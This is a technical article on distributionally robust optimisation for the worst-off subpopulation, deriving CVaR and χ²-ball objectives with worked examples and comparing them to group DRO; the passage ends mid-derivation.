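# Distributionally Robust Optimisation for the Worst-Off Subpopulation: Minimum Subpopulation Probability and CVaR-Style Objectives

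## Average loss, hidden groups and the minimum subpopulation size

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a statistical or machine-learning model to do well on the worst distribution in some set around the training distribution, rather than on the training distribution alone. In one branch of DRO, the modeller chooses a minimum fraction of the data, and the set consists of every subpopulation that makes up at least that fraction. Training lowers the largest average loss among these subpopulations, and nobody has to list them, describe them or label their members.

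A model's loss on an example, written ℓ, measures how badly it did on that example. The loss might be the squared error of a price estimate, or 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. Most training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the model with the lowest average loss over the training data. Every example counts equally in that average, so a group that supplies a tenth of the examples has a tenth of the weight. A change that makes the model slightly better on the other nine tenths can therefore lower the average even if it makes the model much worse on this group.

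### A 90/10 mixture

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which everyone in one group of users has the value −1 and everyone in the other has +1. The model must give a single number θ for everybody, and a user with value Z incurs the loss (θ − Z)². The paper starts with equal groups, but here 90% of users are at −1 and 10% at +1. The average loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8. There the majority's loss is 0.2² = 0.04 and the minority's is 1.8² = 3.24, eighty-one times as much. The average over all users is 0.36, and someone who saw only this average would have little reason to suspect a problem. Setting θ = 0 would give both groups a loss of 1, but this would raise the average to 1, so ERM selects θ = −0.8 instead.

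As the minority gets smaller, its loss rises and the average loss falls, which makes the minority's high loss harder to notice. If the minority's share is s, the ERM guess is −1 + 2s, the minority's loss is 4(1 − s)² and the average loss is 4s(1 − s). At s = 0.01, the average falls to about 0.04 while the minority's loss rises to 3.92. Hashimoto and colleagues call this combination of a low average loss and a high loss in a small group "representation disparity".

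The conflict in this toy problem arises because the model can give only one number. A model that could tell the groups apart from its inputs could serve both. Speech recognition offers mixed evidence at best that larger models trained on more data do this. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran 16 prominent speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. They measured word error rate, roughly the share of words a system gets wrong. The average gap between a standard accent and the worst-served one ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points across the datasets, and it shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight.

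Developers who test on a pooled average may never see a large rise in errors for a small group. In VoxPopuli, a speech corpus that some developers use, accented English accounts for 29 of 1,800 transcribed hours. Metzger and colleagues found minority accents whose error rate rose by as much as 65 points from one generation of systems to the next. An increase of that size across all 29 hours would raise the corpus's average error rate by about one point.

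### Subpopulations and their minimum size

Guarding against this without labels takes a definition of a group that does not mention labels. Let P be the distribution from which the data come. A distribution Q is a subpopulation of P with share α if

P = αQ + (1 − α)Q′

for some other distribution Q′. The equation is a recipe for sampling: with probability α draw an example from Q, otherwise draw one from Q′, and the result has distribution P. Q could be the speakers of one dialect. It could equally be a scatter of examples with nothing in common that anyone could put into words.

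The modeller then fixes α₀, the minimum subpopulation probability, which is the smallest share that a subpopulation may have and still count. The worst-case subpopulation loss of a model θ is

W(θ) = sup { E_Q[ℓ(θ; Z)] : P = αQ + (1 − α)Q′ for some α ≥ α₀ and some Q′ },

where E_Q is the average over Q and "sup" is, for practical purposes, the maximum. Robust training picks the θ with the smallest W(θ). The guarantee is immediate. A group with a share of at least α₀ is one of the Qs in the set, so its average loss cannot exceed W(θ), whoever its members are. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) relies on the same inequality to bound how far the performance of an AI agent can shift, on any large enough subgroup, between one version and the next.

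Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) set up their training problem this way in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, with α₀ below one half because they are concerned with minorities. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) applies the definition to a trained model, using the worst-case loss as a test score rather than a training objective.

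With a finite dataset, the definition limits the weight on each example. Because (1 − α)Q′ cannot be negative, Q can put at most 1/α times as much probability on an example as P does. Each of N examples has probability 1/N under P, so a subpopulation is a set of weights that add up to 1, each at most 1/(α₀N). Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) state the problem in this form in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

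If a model has losses 1, 2, 3, …, 10 on ten examples, the worst-case weighting puts as much weight as the cap allows on the example with loss 10, then on the one with loss 9, and so on until the weight runs out.

| α₀ | Cap on each weight | Losses that carry weight | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 to 10 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 6 to 10 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 9 and 10 | 9.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

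At α₀ = 1, the only admissible subpopulation is the whole population, so the objective is the average loss. At α₀ = 0.1, it is the largest loss. In between, it is the average of the worst α₀ share of losses, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). This share need not be a whole number of examples. At α₀ = 0.25, each example's weight is capped at 0.4, so the losses 10 and 9 each get a weight of 0.4, the loss 8 gets the remaining 0.2, and the objective is 9.2.

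The table holds the model fixed, but in training α₀ also affects which model is chosen, as the 90/10 mixture shows. With α₀ = 0.5, a subpopulation can give the minority a weight of at most 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the best guess moves from −0.8 to −0.6. The minority's loss falls from 3.24 to 2.56, while the average rises only from 0.36 to 0.40. With α₀ = 0.2, the minority's weight can reach one half. The best guess is then 0, both groups have a loss of 1, and the average is nearly triple its original value. Lowering α₀ further does not change the best guess, because any move away from 0 would raise one group's loss.

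Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove a general version of this for groups whose data scatter around different centres with equal Gaussian noise. At α = 1, the CVaR solution is the average of the centres, weighted by group size. As α goes to 0, it approaches the point that minimises the greatest distance to any centre. Someone who knew all the groups would choose this same point to protect the worst-off one.

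The ten-loss calculation allows subpopulations defined by any criterion, including the observed outcome. This is the joint worst case. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong argue for a narrower, covariate-based version, in which subpopulations are defined by inputs alone and the loss at each input is first averaged over the possible outcomes. The covariate-based figure is never larger than the joint one, but it is harder to estimate because most datasets contain only one outcome for each input.

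### What the modeller needs to know

W(θ) needs only one fact about the groups, α₀, which is a lower bound on the smallest group's share. In the set-up of Hashimoto and colleagues, the data come from K groups, and the modeller doesn't know K, the groups' shares, or who belongs to which group. The modeller still has to choose α₀ and can set it too high or too low. If α₀ is higher than a group's true share, that group has no guarantee. A very low α₀ formally gives every group a guarantee, but the objective may then depend on only a few examples. In the table, the objective at α₀ = 0.1 depends on a single example, which might be a data-entry error.

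Methods that don't need group labels matter because the labels are often missing. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong give the example of US lenders, who may ask applicants about race only to show that they comply with anti-discrimination rules. In medicine, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity.

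Good records may also miss the attributes that distinguish the worst-off group. Bissoto and colleagues trained a network to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, using a dataset with more than 80 annotated factors. Its accuracy was 0.87 over 22,281 test images, and between 0.80 and 0.94 when they split the images by recorded attributes such as age, race or the presence of other findings. Then they clustered the images using the network's own predictions and features from a separate vision-language model. This gave 15 groups, each with 1% to 20% of the images, and accuracy in the worst group was 0.61. The comparison somewhat favours clustering, because the network predicted an enlarged heart for nearly everyone in that group, and sorting images partly by prediction tends to group such cases together. Even so, about 98% of the patients in that group without enlarged hearts got a false alarm,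 and the breakdowns by sex, age and race showed little sign of this.

### Known groups: the contrast with group DRO

Group DRO is a more direct method when every training example has a group label. In the form given by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, it minimises the largest average loss over the listed groups. Their Waterbirds dataset has 4,795 training photographs, of which 56, or 1.2%, show waterbirds against a land background. An ERM network classified 97.3% of test photographs correctly on average and 60.0% in its worst group; on a dataset of celebrity faces, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Group DRO can target the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land because they are labelled. Without the labels, a modeller would have to set α₀ near 0.012 and also guard against every other 1.2% of the data, including a great many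 subsets that correspond to no real group.

The ten losses illustrate how much more pessimistic the objective can be when the groups are unknown. Suppose the real groups are the examples with odd losses and those with even losses, each half of the data. Their averages are 5 and 6, so the group DRO objective is 6. The worst case over all subpopulations of at least one half is 8. Sagawa and colleagues object to broad sets of distributions because they can lead to overly pessimistic models. The difference also appears in practice. On CivilComments, a text-classification benchmark with 16 evaluation groups, *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of about 0.02 for ERM, 0.230 for CVaR training without group labels and 0.516 for a method that uses them.

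So labels are useful if they name the groups that matter. Group DRO gives no guarantee for a group missing from the list, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026), on medical imaging, notes that group-robust methods typically assume a group structure that developers may not have. But the label-free approach cannot replace labels when the concern is a particular demographic group. Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for decisions on loans, criminality or admissions, partly because the worst subpopulation it finds may not be one that has suffered from historical bias.

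### Origins

Most of these methods are older than their use on hidden groups. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace planning for the worst distribution to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Early work mostly considered sets containing every distribution with given moments. Since very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, these sets include implausible cases that plentiful data would rule out. In 2013 Ben-Tal and colleagues instead used neighbourhoods of the observed data, which contain all distributions within a certain divergence of it. A divergence measures how far apart two distributions are.

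CVaR optimisation comes from finance. In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (1999, published in the *Journal of Risk* in 2000), Rockafellar and Uryasev sought a better way to limit large portfolio losses. The popular measure was value at risk, the loss that a portfolio will not exceed with, say, 95% probability. It does not depend on how bad the remaining 5% of cases are, and it is awkward to minimise. The value at risk of two portfolios combined can also exceed the sum of their separate values. CVaR is the average loss over the remaining 5%, and Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula with one extra variable that makes it easy to minimise. Their levels of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 are values of 1 − α₀, so 0.95 corresponds to α₀ = 0.05. Their abstract also mentions uses outside finance.

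The move to unlabelled groups in machine learning began in 2018. Duchi and Namkoong explained that CVaR at level α is the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of that size. They also distinguished two purposes that were easy to confuse in the earlier literature on divergences. A modeller who wants protection from sampling error can shrink the neighbourhood as data accumulate, but one who wants to protect a minority has to keep it fixed, because a group that makes up 10% of the population still makes up 10% of a larger sample.

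In the same year, Hashimoto and colleagues used a divergence neighbourhood wide enough to contain every group above the minimum share, and tried the method on an autocomplete system with paid participants. They present the method as an instance of John Rawls's difference principle, which favours the arrangement that is best for the worst-off group, and accept that the standard criticisms of Rawls, including that his principle is extremely risk-averse, also apply to their objective.

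## Why the worst subpopulation is the tail of the losses

For any fixed model, the worst-case subpopulation loss W(θ) is the average of the worst α₀ share of losses. It is also the smallest value, over all numbers η, of

η + E[(ℓ − η)₊]/α₀.

Here η is a loss level called the threshold, (x)₊ is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the whole population P. The tail average is easier to interpret, and the formula with η is easier to minimise. Both expressions follow from the definition of a subpopulation.

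### A cap on the likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio L = dQ/dP is the weight a subpopulation Q gives each example relative to P. It is 2 for an example that appears twice as often in Q as in P, and 0 for one that Q leaves out. The average of L under P is 1 because the probabilities in Q add up to 1. The average loss over Q is E[Lℓ], where the expectation is also under P.

A subpopulation has a share of at least α₀ exactly when L never exceeds 1/α₀. One direction is the cap on weights already derived: a subpopulation with share α ≥ α₀ has L ≤ 1/α ≤ 1/α₀. For the converse, suppose that L ≤ 1/α₀ everywhere and α₀ < 1. Then P − α₀Q is nowhere negative, and its total is 1 − α₀. Dividing it by 1 − α₀ gives a proper distribution Q′, and P = α₀Q + (1 − α₀)Q′, as the definition requires. (If α₀ = 1, a ratio that averages 1 and never exceeds 1 must equal 1, so Q = P.)

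Finding the worst subpopulation now means finding the L that maximises E[Lℓ] subject to 0 ≤ L ≤ 1/α₀ and E[L] = 1.

This cap appears in several forms. Duchi and Namkoong cap the Rényi divergence of infinite order, which is the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio, at log(1/α₀). Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write the cap as 1 + ε and call the result a "budgeted" uncertainty set, so their ε = 3 corresponds to α₀ = 0.25. Chen, Shi and Soh (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*, recover both CVaR minimisation and group DRO as special cases of a more general formulation that compares distributions defined on different spaces.

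### The highest losses get the largest weights

Take any admissible L and any number η. Because L averages 1,

E[Lℓ] = η + E[L(ℓ − η)] ≤ η + E[L(ℓ − η)₊] ≤ η + E[(ℓ − η)₊]/α₀.

The total cannot decrease when we replace ℓ − η by its positive part and then replace L by its cap. W(θ) is therefore at most the right-hand side for every η.

It remains to find an L and an η for which neither replacement changes anything. Taking the positive part makes no difference if L = 0 wherever the loss is below η. Raising L to the cap makes no difference if L is already 1/α₀ wherever the loss is above η. For examples whose loss is exactly η, any admissible value of L will do, since ℓ − η is zero there. The only remaining requirement is that L average 1. Examples above η contribute P(ℓ > η)/α₀ to this average, and those exactly at η can contribute anything from 0 to P(ℓ = η)/α₀. An average of 1 is therefore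 possible exactly when

P(ℓ > η) ≤ α₀ ≤ P(ℓ ≥ η).

An η that meets this condition is a (1 − α₀) quantile of the losses, meaning that at most a share α₀ of them lie above η and at least a share α₀ lie at or above it. Such an η always exists for α₀ between 0 and 1, so the bound is attained. The worst subpopulation puts the maximum weight on losses above the quantile and none on losses below it. The minimum over η equals W(θ) and occurs at this quantile.

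For a finite dataset, Gotoh and colleagues derive the weights with a greedy algorithm for the continuous knapsack problem. The algorithm packs the most valuable items first and cuts the last one to fit. In the ten-loss example with α₀ = 0.25, the quantile is 8, because two of the ten losses are above 8 and three are at or above it. L is 4 for the losses 9 and 10, which together contribute 0.8 to the average of L. The loss 8 contributes the remaining 0.2, so its L is 2. Dividing each L by ten gives the weights that produce the earlier figure of 9.2.

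The fractional weight at the boundary affects the answer. The losses strictly above 8 average 9.5 and those at or above 8 average 9, but the worst case is 9.2. The talk abstract *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes CVaR as a weighted average of the quantile and the mean loss beyond it, with weights that depend on how CVaR "splits the atom" of probability at the quantile. Here that average is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 9.5 = 9.2.

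When α₀ is only slightly below 1, the worst subpopulation leaves out only the easiest examples. Gotoh and colleagues show that, as the cap 1 + ε rises from 1, the objective initially grows at a rate equal to the mean loss minus the smallest loss. For the ten losses, that rate is 5.5 − 1 = 4.5. With α₀ = 0.9, the loss of 1 drops out, the other nine get equal weight, and the objective rises from 5.5 to 6. The largest loss, 10, affects this rate only through the mean.

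### Checking the threshold

The formula with η gives the same results for the ten losses:

| η | Value at α₀ = 0.25 | Value at α₀ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 11 |
| 7 | 9.4 | 10 |
| 8 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 9 | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

At α₀ = 0.25, the minimum is at the quantile, η = 8. At α₀ = 0.2, every η from 8 to 9 is a quantile, because exactly two losses lie above any level between 8 and 9, and the formula gives 9.5 for every η in that range.

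The pattern follows from the slope of the formula. Raising η slightly adds the same amount to the first term but shrinks the excess of every loss still above η. The slope is therefore 1 − P(ℓ > η)/α₀, which is negative when more than a fraction α₀ of the losses exceed η. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove their version of the result by setting this derivative to zero. They assume that no single loss value has positive probability, which is never true of a finite dataset. They leave the general case to a later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*. *Explicit Reformulation of Discrete Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2025) also proves that the quantile remains a minimiser for discrete losses, although the function of η can have kinks.

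The threshold marks where the tail begins, but the average loss within the tail can be much larger. In an example from Rockafellar and Uryasev, a hedged options portfolio has a 95% quantile loss of −205,927, meaning that it gains at least 205,927 with probability 0.95. In the remaining 5% of cases, it loses 1,183,040 on average.

### One minimisation in place of a minimax

Robust training, as first stated, sets two searches against each other. The modeller looks for the θ with the smallest worst case, and for every candidate θ there is an inner maximisation over subpopulations, which on N examples means N weights. The dual formula replaces that inner maximisation with a minimisation over a single number, so that training becomes

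minimise η + E[(ℓ(θ; Z) − η)₊]/α₀ over θ and η together.

Rockafellar and Uryasev show that a pair (θ, η) solves this problem exactly when θ minimises CVaR and η is a minimising threshold for that θ. The modeller doesn't have to compute the quantile first, because the same minimisation produces it.

If the loss is convex in θ, the combined problem is jointly convex in θ and η, so any local minimum is also global. The loss minus η is jointly convex, and taking the positive part preserves this because (x)₊ is convex and nondecreasing. Averaging over examples, dividing by α₀ and adding η also preserve convexity. Minimising over η then leaves a convex function of θ, so W(θ) is convex.

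With N examples, one can also introduce a variable uᵢ for each, require uᵢ ≥ 0 and uᵢ ≥ ℓᵢ − η, and minimise η + (u₁ + … + u_N)/(α₀N). If the losses are linear in θ, as portfolio losses are, and any other constraints are linear too, this is a linear programme, which standard software can solve. Rockafellar and Uryasev did this for a portfolio of three assets with up to 20,000 simulated returns, and each run took at most about a minute and a half on a 300 MHz Pentium II.

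For a neural network, whose loss is not convex in its parameters, the dual formula still holds at every θ and the two problems still have the same minimum, but a local minimum is no longer guaranteed to be a global one.

The proof also covers the covariate-based worst case. Duchi and colleagues replace ℓ with the average loss at each input, E[ℓ | X], and obtain the same formula with the same α₀. This version is never larger than the joint one, because averaging over outcomes before taking the positive part lets losses above and below η offset each other.

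### From the overall mean to the minimax point

Duchi and Namkoong consider a mixture of groups with different centres and equal Gaussian noise. The model is a single point θ, and the loss is half the squared distance from θ to a group member's value. As α₀ falls from 1 towards 0, the solution moves from the overall mean towards the minimax point, which is the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the group centres. Group sizes affect the overall mean but not the minimax point.

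The group sizes stop affecting the solution as α₀ falls because of how Gaussian tails behave. The threshold is the (1 − α₀) quantile of the losses, and it grows without limit as α₀ falls because the noise is unbounded. For some θ other than the minimax point, let one group's centre lie at distance d₁ from θ and another's at a smaller distance d₂. As t grows, the chance that a member lies more than t away from θ shrinks for both groups, but the ratio of the farther group's chance to the nearer group's grows roughly like exp(t(d₁ − d₂)). This ratio eventually outweighs any fixed difference in group size, so nearly all of the tail beyond a high enough threshold comes from the farthest groups. Moving θ towards the minimax point then lowers the objective, so θ cannot be the solution once α₀ is small enough.

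Convergence to this limit can be slow. The 90/10 mixture with centres −1 and +1 has its minimax point at 0. Without noise, the best guess reaches 0 once α₀ falls to 0.2. The last column below shows the numerical solutions with noise of variance 1 added.

| α₀ | Best guess without noise | Best guess with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 0.5 | −0.60 | −0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.64 |
| 0.01 | 0 | −0.44 |
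| 0.001 | 0 | −0.34 |

Even when α₀ equals the minority's true share of 0.1, the noisy solution moves only a fifth of the way from −0.8 to 0. Minority members make up about 38% of the tail, and the rest are majority members whose noise has put them far from the guess. This also assumes that noise is equal across groups. If one group's values were more widely scattered than the others', that group would dominate the extreme tail wherever its centre lay.

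### What the bound covers

W(θ) bounds the average loss of every group that makes up at least α₀ of the distribution P. If W(θ) is computed on training data, the bound covers only groups within those data, and extending it to new data requires a separate statistical argument.

A group with share s < α₀ can have an average loss above W(θ). If losses are never negative, its average loss is still at most (α₀/s)·W(θ), because the group can be part of a subpopulation with share α₀, in which it has weight s/α₀. In the noiseless mixture with α₀ = 0.5, the best guess of −0.6 has W = 0.64. The minority, with a share of 0.1, has a loss of 2.56, which is within the weaker bound of 5 × 0.64 = 3.2.

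The tail may not be a meaningful group. Its members may share only a high loss under the current model, and a different model may have a different tail. Some may have high losses only because their outcomes were unlucky, which is why Duchi and colleagues consider the joint worst case too pessimistic. A large W(θ) therefore doesn't establish that any recognisable group is doing badly, although a small W(θ) does mean that every large enough group has a low average loss.

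### Other robust objectives as mixtures of CVaRs

CVaR is also the building block for a large family of other objectives, the law-invariant coherent risk measures. A risk measure is law-invariant if it depends only on the distribution of losses, not on which examples have them. It is coherent if it satisfies four axioms, which Pichler and Shapiro (2012) list in *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations*: raising losses never lowers the objective; the objective for a weighted average of two sets of losses is never more than the same weighted average of their objectives; adding a constant to every loss adds that constant to the objective; and multiplying every loss by a positive factor multiplies the objective by that factor.

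The Kusuoka representation expresses every such objective as a worst-case mixture of CVaRs. Each mixture averages CVaR over tail sizes α₀ drawn from a probability distribution. Each objective has a set of permitted distributions, and its value is the largest average that any of them gives. Plain CVaR needs only one distribution, which puts all its weight on a single α₀.

The worst case over a set of distributions with both a floor and a cap on the likelihood ratio also needs only one CVaR term. Suppose every example's weight must stay between 0.5 and 2.5 times its ordinary weight. A formula in Gotoh and colleagues then gives the worst case as half the overall mean plus half the CVaR at α₀ = 0.25. For the ten losses, this is 0.5 × 5.5 + 0.5 × 9.2 = 7.35.

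Group DRO with fixed groups generally falls outside the family because its value depends on which examples have the high losses. In the ten-loss example, that value is 6 if the groups are the odd and even losses, but 8 if they are the lower and upper halves, although the losses are the same.

Earlier proofs of the representation assumed that no single outcome has positive probability, which excludes finite datasets. *Risk Forms* (2018) proves a version for arbitrary probability distributions, treating the objective as a function of both the losses and the distribution. The set of lotteries representing an objective is not unique, but Pichler and Shapiro show that every objective in the family has a unique smallest closed set when no single outcome has positive probability.

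Duchi and Namkoong apply the representation to objectives that limit a divergence from P, including the χ² divergence. These objectives are also worst-case mixtures of CVaRs, so they protect subpopulations of many sizes at once. But Duchi and Namkoong say it is challenging to determine exactly which sizes correspond to a given limit on the divergence.

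## The square-root-of-second-moment objective

CVaR gives nearly the same weight to a loss just above the threshold as to one far beyond it. Hashimoto and colleagues minimise a different objective, in which an example's weight grows with its loss. For a fixed model, it is the smallest value, over all η, of

C·√E[(ℓ − η)₊²] + η,

where C is a number greater than 1. CVaR divides the average excess over η by α₀. This objective instead multiplies the root mean square of the excess by C. It is also a worst case over a set of distributions, but the set limits the average square of the likelihood ratio rather than its largest value.

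### The χ² ball and its dual

The χ² divergence of Q from P is E[(L − 1)²], where L = dQ/dP. Because L averages 1, this equals E[L²] − 1. If Q is the distribution of a group containing a fifth of the examples, L is 5 inside the group and 0 outside it. Then E[L²] = 0.2 × 25 = 5, and the divergence is 4.

The χ² ball of radius r contains every Q with E[L²] ≤ 1 + r. The largest expected loss over this ball equals the objective above with C = √(1 + r). One half of the proof follows the CVaR argument until the last step. For any Q in the ball and any η,

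E[Lℓ] ≤ η + E[L(ℓ − η)₊] ≤ η + √E[L²]·√E[(ℓ − η)₊²].

The last inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which bounds the average of a product by the product of the factors' root mean squares. Since √E[L²] is at most √(1 + r), no distribution in the ball has an expected loss above the objective.

The other half needs a Q that attains the bound. Cauchy–Schwarz is an equality when the two factors are proportional, which suggests

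L = (ℓ − η)₊ / E[(ℓ − η)₊],

the formula that Levy and colleagues give for the worst-case weights. This L averages 1 and is zero below η, so the first inequality also becomes an equality. It remains to choose η so that E[L²] is exactly 1 + r, or

E[(ℓ − η)₊²] = (1 + r)·(E[(ℓ − η)₊])².

When η is far below every loss, all the excesses are about the same size, so the ratio of their mean square to their squared mean is close to 1. As η approaches the largest loss, the ratio approaches 1/p, where p is the share of examples that have that loss. A suitable η therefore exists whenever 1 + r is between 1 and 1/p. If 1 + r is larger than 1/p, Q can consist entirely of the examples with the largest loss, and the objective equals that loss.

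The objective is jointly convex in θ and η if the loss is convex in θ, because the root mean square of nonnegative numbers is convex and never falls when one of them rises. The argument for CVaR is much the same. For a fixed model, finding η is a one-dimensional search.

### Choosing C for a given α₀

A subpopulation with share α has L ≤ 1/α, so L² ≤ L/α for every example. Averaging gives E[L²] ≤ 1/α, and the Cauchy–Schwarz argument becomes

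E_Q[ℓ] ≤ η + α^(−1/2)·√E[(ℓ − η)₊²].

If α is at least 1/C², then α^(−1/2) is at most C. The objective with coefficient C therefore bounds the average loss of every subpopulation with probability at least 1/C². To protect every subpopulation with probability at least α₀, a modeller can set C = α₀^(−1/2), which corresponds to r = 1/α₀ − 1. The bound holds for every threshold η, so a poor choice of η loosens the bound but does not invalidate it.

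With any smaller C, the formula can fall below a group's average loss. Suppose a share α₀ of the examples have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. The first group's average loss is 1, but at η = 0 the formula gives C√α₀, which is less than 1 if C is less than α₀^(−1/2).

With this choice of C, the χ² ball contains every subpopulation that CVaR at level α₀ considers, so the objective is never below CVaR. It can be higher because the ball also contains other distributions. For the losses 1, 2, …, 10 at α₀ = 0.2, C is √5 ≈ 2.24, the minimising threshold is 9 − 2/√3 ≈ 7.85, and the objective is about 9.58, compared with 9.5 for CVaR.

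| Loss | Excess over 7.85 | Weight in the second-moment objective | Weight in CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15 | 0.622 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1.15 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0 |
| 7 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The example with loss 10 has a likelihood ratio of L = 6.2, which is above the limit of 5 for a subpopulation with share 0.2. The worst distribution in the ball is therefore a subpopulation with a share of about 16%. It stays in the ball because its other likelihood ratios are small enough to keep the average squared ratio at 5.

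Squaring makes the weights proportional to the excess, because the derivative of (ℓ − η)₊² with respect to ℓ is 2(ℓ − η)₊. Gradient-based training multiplies each example's gradient by its weight, so the example with loss 10 counts about fourteen times as much as the one with loss 8. This is useful if very high losses come from a badly served group, but harmful if they come from wrong labels.

The weights also change smoothly as the losses change. For the ten losses at α₀ = 0.2, the second-moment objective has a single minimising threshold, unlike CVaR. Its worst-case weights are unique whenever the objective is below the largest loss. Duchi and Namkoong use this uniqueness to compute gradients in their experiments.

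The objective can also be written as a tail average plus a charge for variation within the tail. Let p be the share of examples with losses above the minimising η, and let m and v be the mean and variance of those losses. If the objective is below the largest loss, it equals

m + √((p/α₀ − 1)·v).

In the ten-loss example, the tail contains the losses 8, 9 and 10, so p = 0.3, m = 9 and v = 2/3. The formula gives 9 + √(0.5 × 2/3) ≈ 9.58. The tail is 30% of the data, although α₀ is 20%, because unequal weights use up some of the limit on E[L²], so the distribution has to spread over more examples.

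### Groups smaller than α₀

At the same α₀, the second-moment objective can give a small group much more weight than CVaR does. For a group with share s below α₀, the largest possible weight under the second-moment objective is s + √(r·s(1 − s)), where r = 1/α₀ − 1, compared with s/α₀ under CVaR.

In the noiseless 90/10 mixture at α₀ = 0.5, the minority's weight can rise to 0.1 + √0.09 = 0.4 under the χ² ball, twice the CVaR limit. The best guess is then −0.2, compared with −0.6 under CVaR. This lowers the minority's loss from 2.56 to 1.44 but raises the average loss from 0.40 to 0.72. The same α₀ therefore gives quite different trade-offs under the two objectives.

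The larger weight also reduces the multiplier in the guarantee for groups below α₀. For nonnegative losses, the bound is again the objective divided by the largest weight the group can have. For a 5% group at α₀ = 0.2, the CVaR bound is four times the CVaR objective, and the second-moment bound is about twice the second-moment objective. The second-moment objective is larger than the CVaR objective, so its bound is not necessarily lower.

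### Three coefficients for the same α₀

Published methods often use a larger C than α₀^(−1/2). Hashimoto and colleagues set the radius to r = (1/α₀ − 1)² and give the coefficient as √(1 + 2(1/α₀ − 1)²). At α₀ = 0.2, the options compare as follows.

| Coefficient | C at α₀ = 0.2 | Smallest share protected, 1/C² | Objective for the ten losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| α₀^(−1/2) | 2.24 | 20% | 9.58 |
| √(1 + (1/α₀ − 1)²) | 4.12 | 5.9% | 10 |
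| √(1 + 2(1/α₀ − 1)²) | 5.74 | 3.0% | 10 |

The two larger coefficients protect subpopulations that make up less than 10% of the data. Because 10% of the data here is a single example, the objective becomes the largest loss.

The 2 under the square root comes from mixing two definitions of the divergence. Duchi and Namkoong define it with a factor of ½. If the divergence is at most ρ, then ½E[(L − 1)²] ≤ ρ, so E[L²] ≤ 1 + 2ρ and C is √(1 + 2ρ). Hashimoto and colleagues define the divergence without the ½, but they take their dual formula from Duchi and Namkoong and keep the 2. The correct coefficient for the ball they define is the middle one in the table. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, use the ½ throughout and get that middle coefficient.

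The larger coefficient has remained in use. Hu and Chen (2024), in *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define the divergence without the ½ but use the coefficient with the 2 in both the theory and the training algorithm. They explain that α = 0.1 means protecting groups that make up at least 10% of the population, but with their coefficient the guarantee extends to groups as small as about 0.6%.

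Every guarantee still holds with the factor of 2, since a larger C only raises the bound, but the factor makes α₀ a misleading description of what a training run protects against. For small α₀, the printed coefficient protects groups with population shares down to about α₀²/2. Protecting groups down to 20% with that formula requires α₀ ≈ 0.41. The discrepancy matters when comparing results across papers or choosing α₀ from a known group size, and matters less when α₀ is tuned on validation data. Protecting much smaller groups than intended also makes the objective depend on fewer examples, which increases its sampling error.

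Separately, the radius (1/α₀ − 1)² can be too small when α₀ is above one half. In their appendix, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a group with share α lies in their ball by replacing (L − 1)² with (1/α − 1)² everywhere. This requires |L − 1| ≤ 1/α − 1. Where L is 0, the left side is 1, so the step fails unless α is at most one half. The group may need a radius of 1/α − 1, which is larger than (1/α − 1)² when α is above one half.

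Suppose that a group making up 80% of examples has a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. The radius (1/0.8 − 1)² = 0.0625 gives an objective of only 0.90, which is below the group's average loss. The printed coefficient, with its extra factor of 2, gives 0.94, which is still too low. It guarantees an upper bound on the group's loss only when α ≤ ⅔. The radius 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25 gives exactly 1.

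This gap does not affect the main use of the method. If the population divides into two or more groups, the smallest has a share of at most one half, and a ball wide enough for that group also contains the larger ones. The claim that Hashimoto and colleagues make for each group with its own radius fails only for a majority group. The proof by Zhai and colleagues must also exclude majority groups.

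### Small radii and the variance of the losses

For a small enough radius, the objective is the mean loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Let μ be the mean of the losses and σ² their variance. Since L − 1 averages zero,

E[Lℓ] = μ + E[(L − 1)(ℓ − μ)] ≤ μ + √r·σ,

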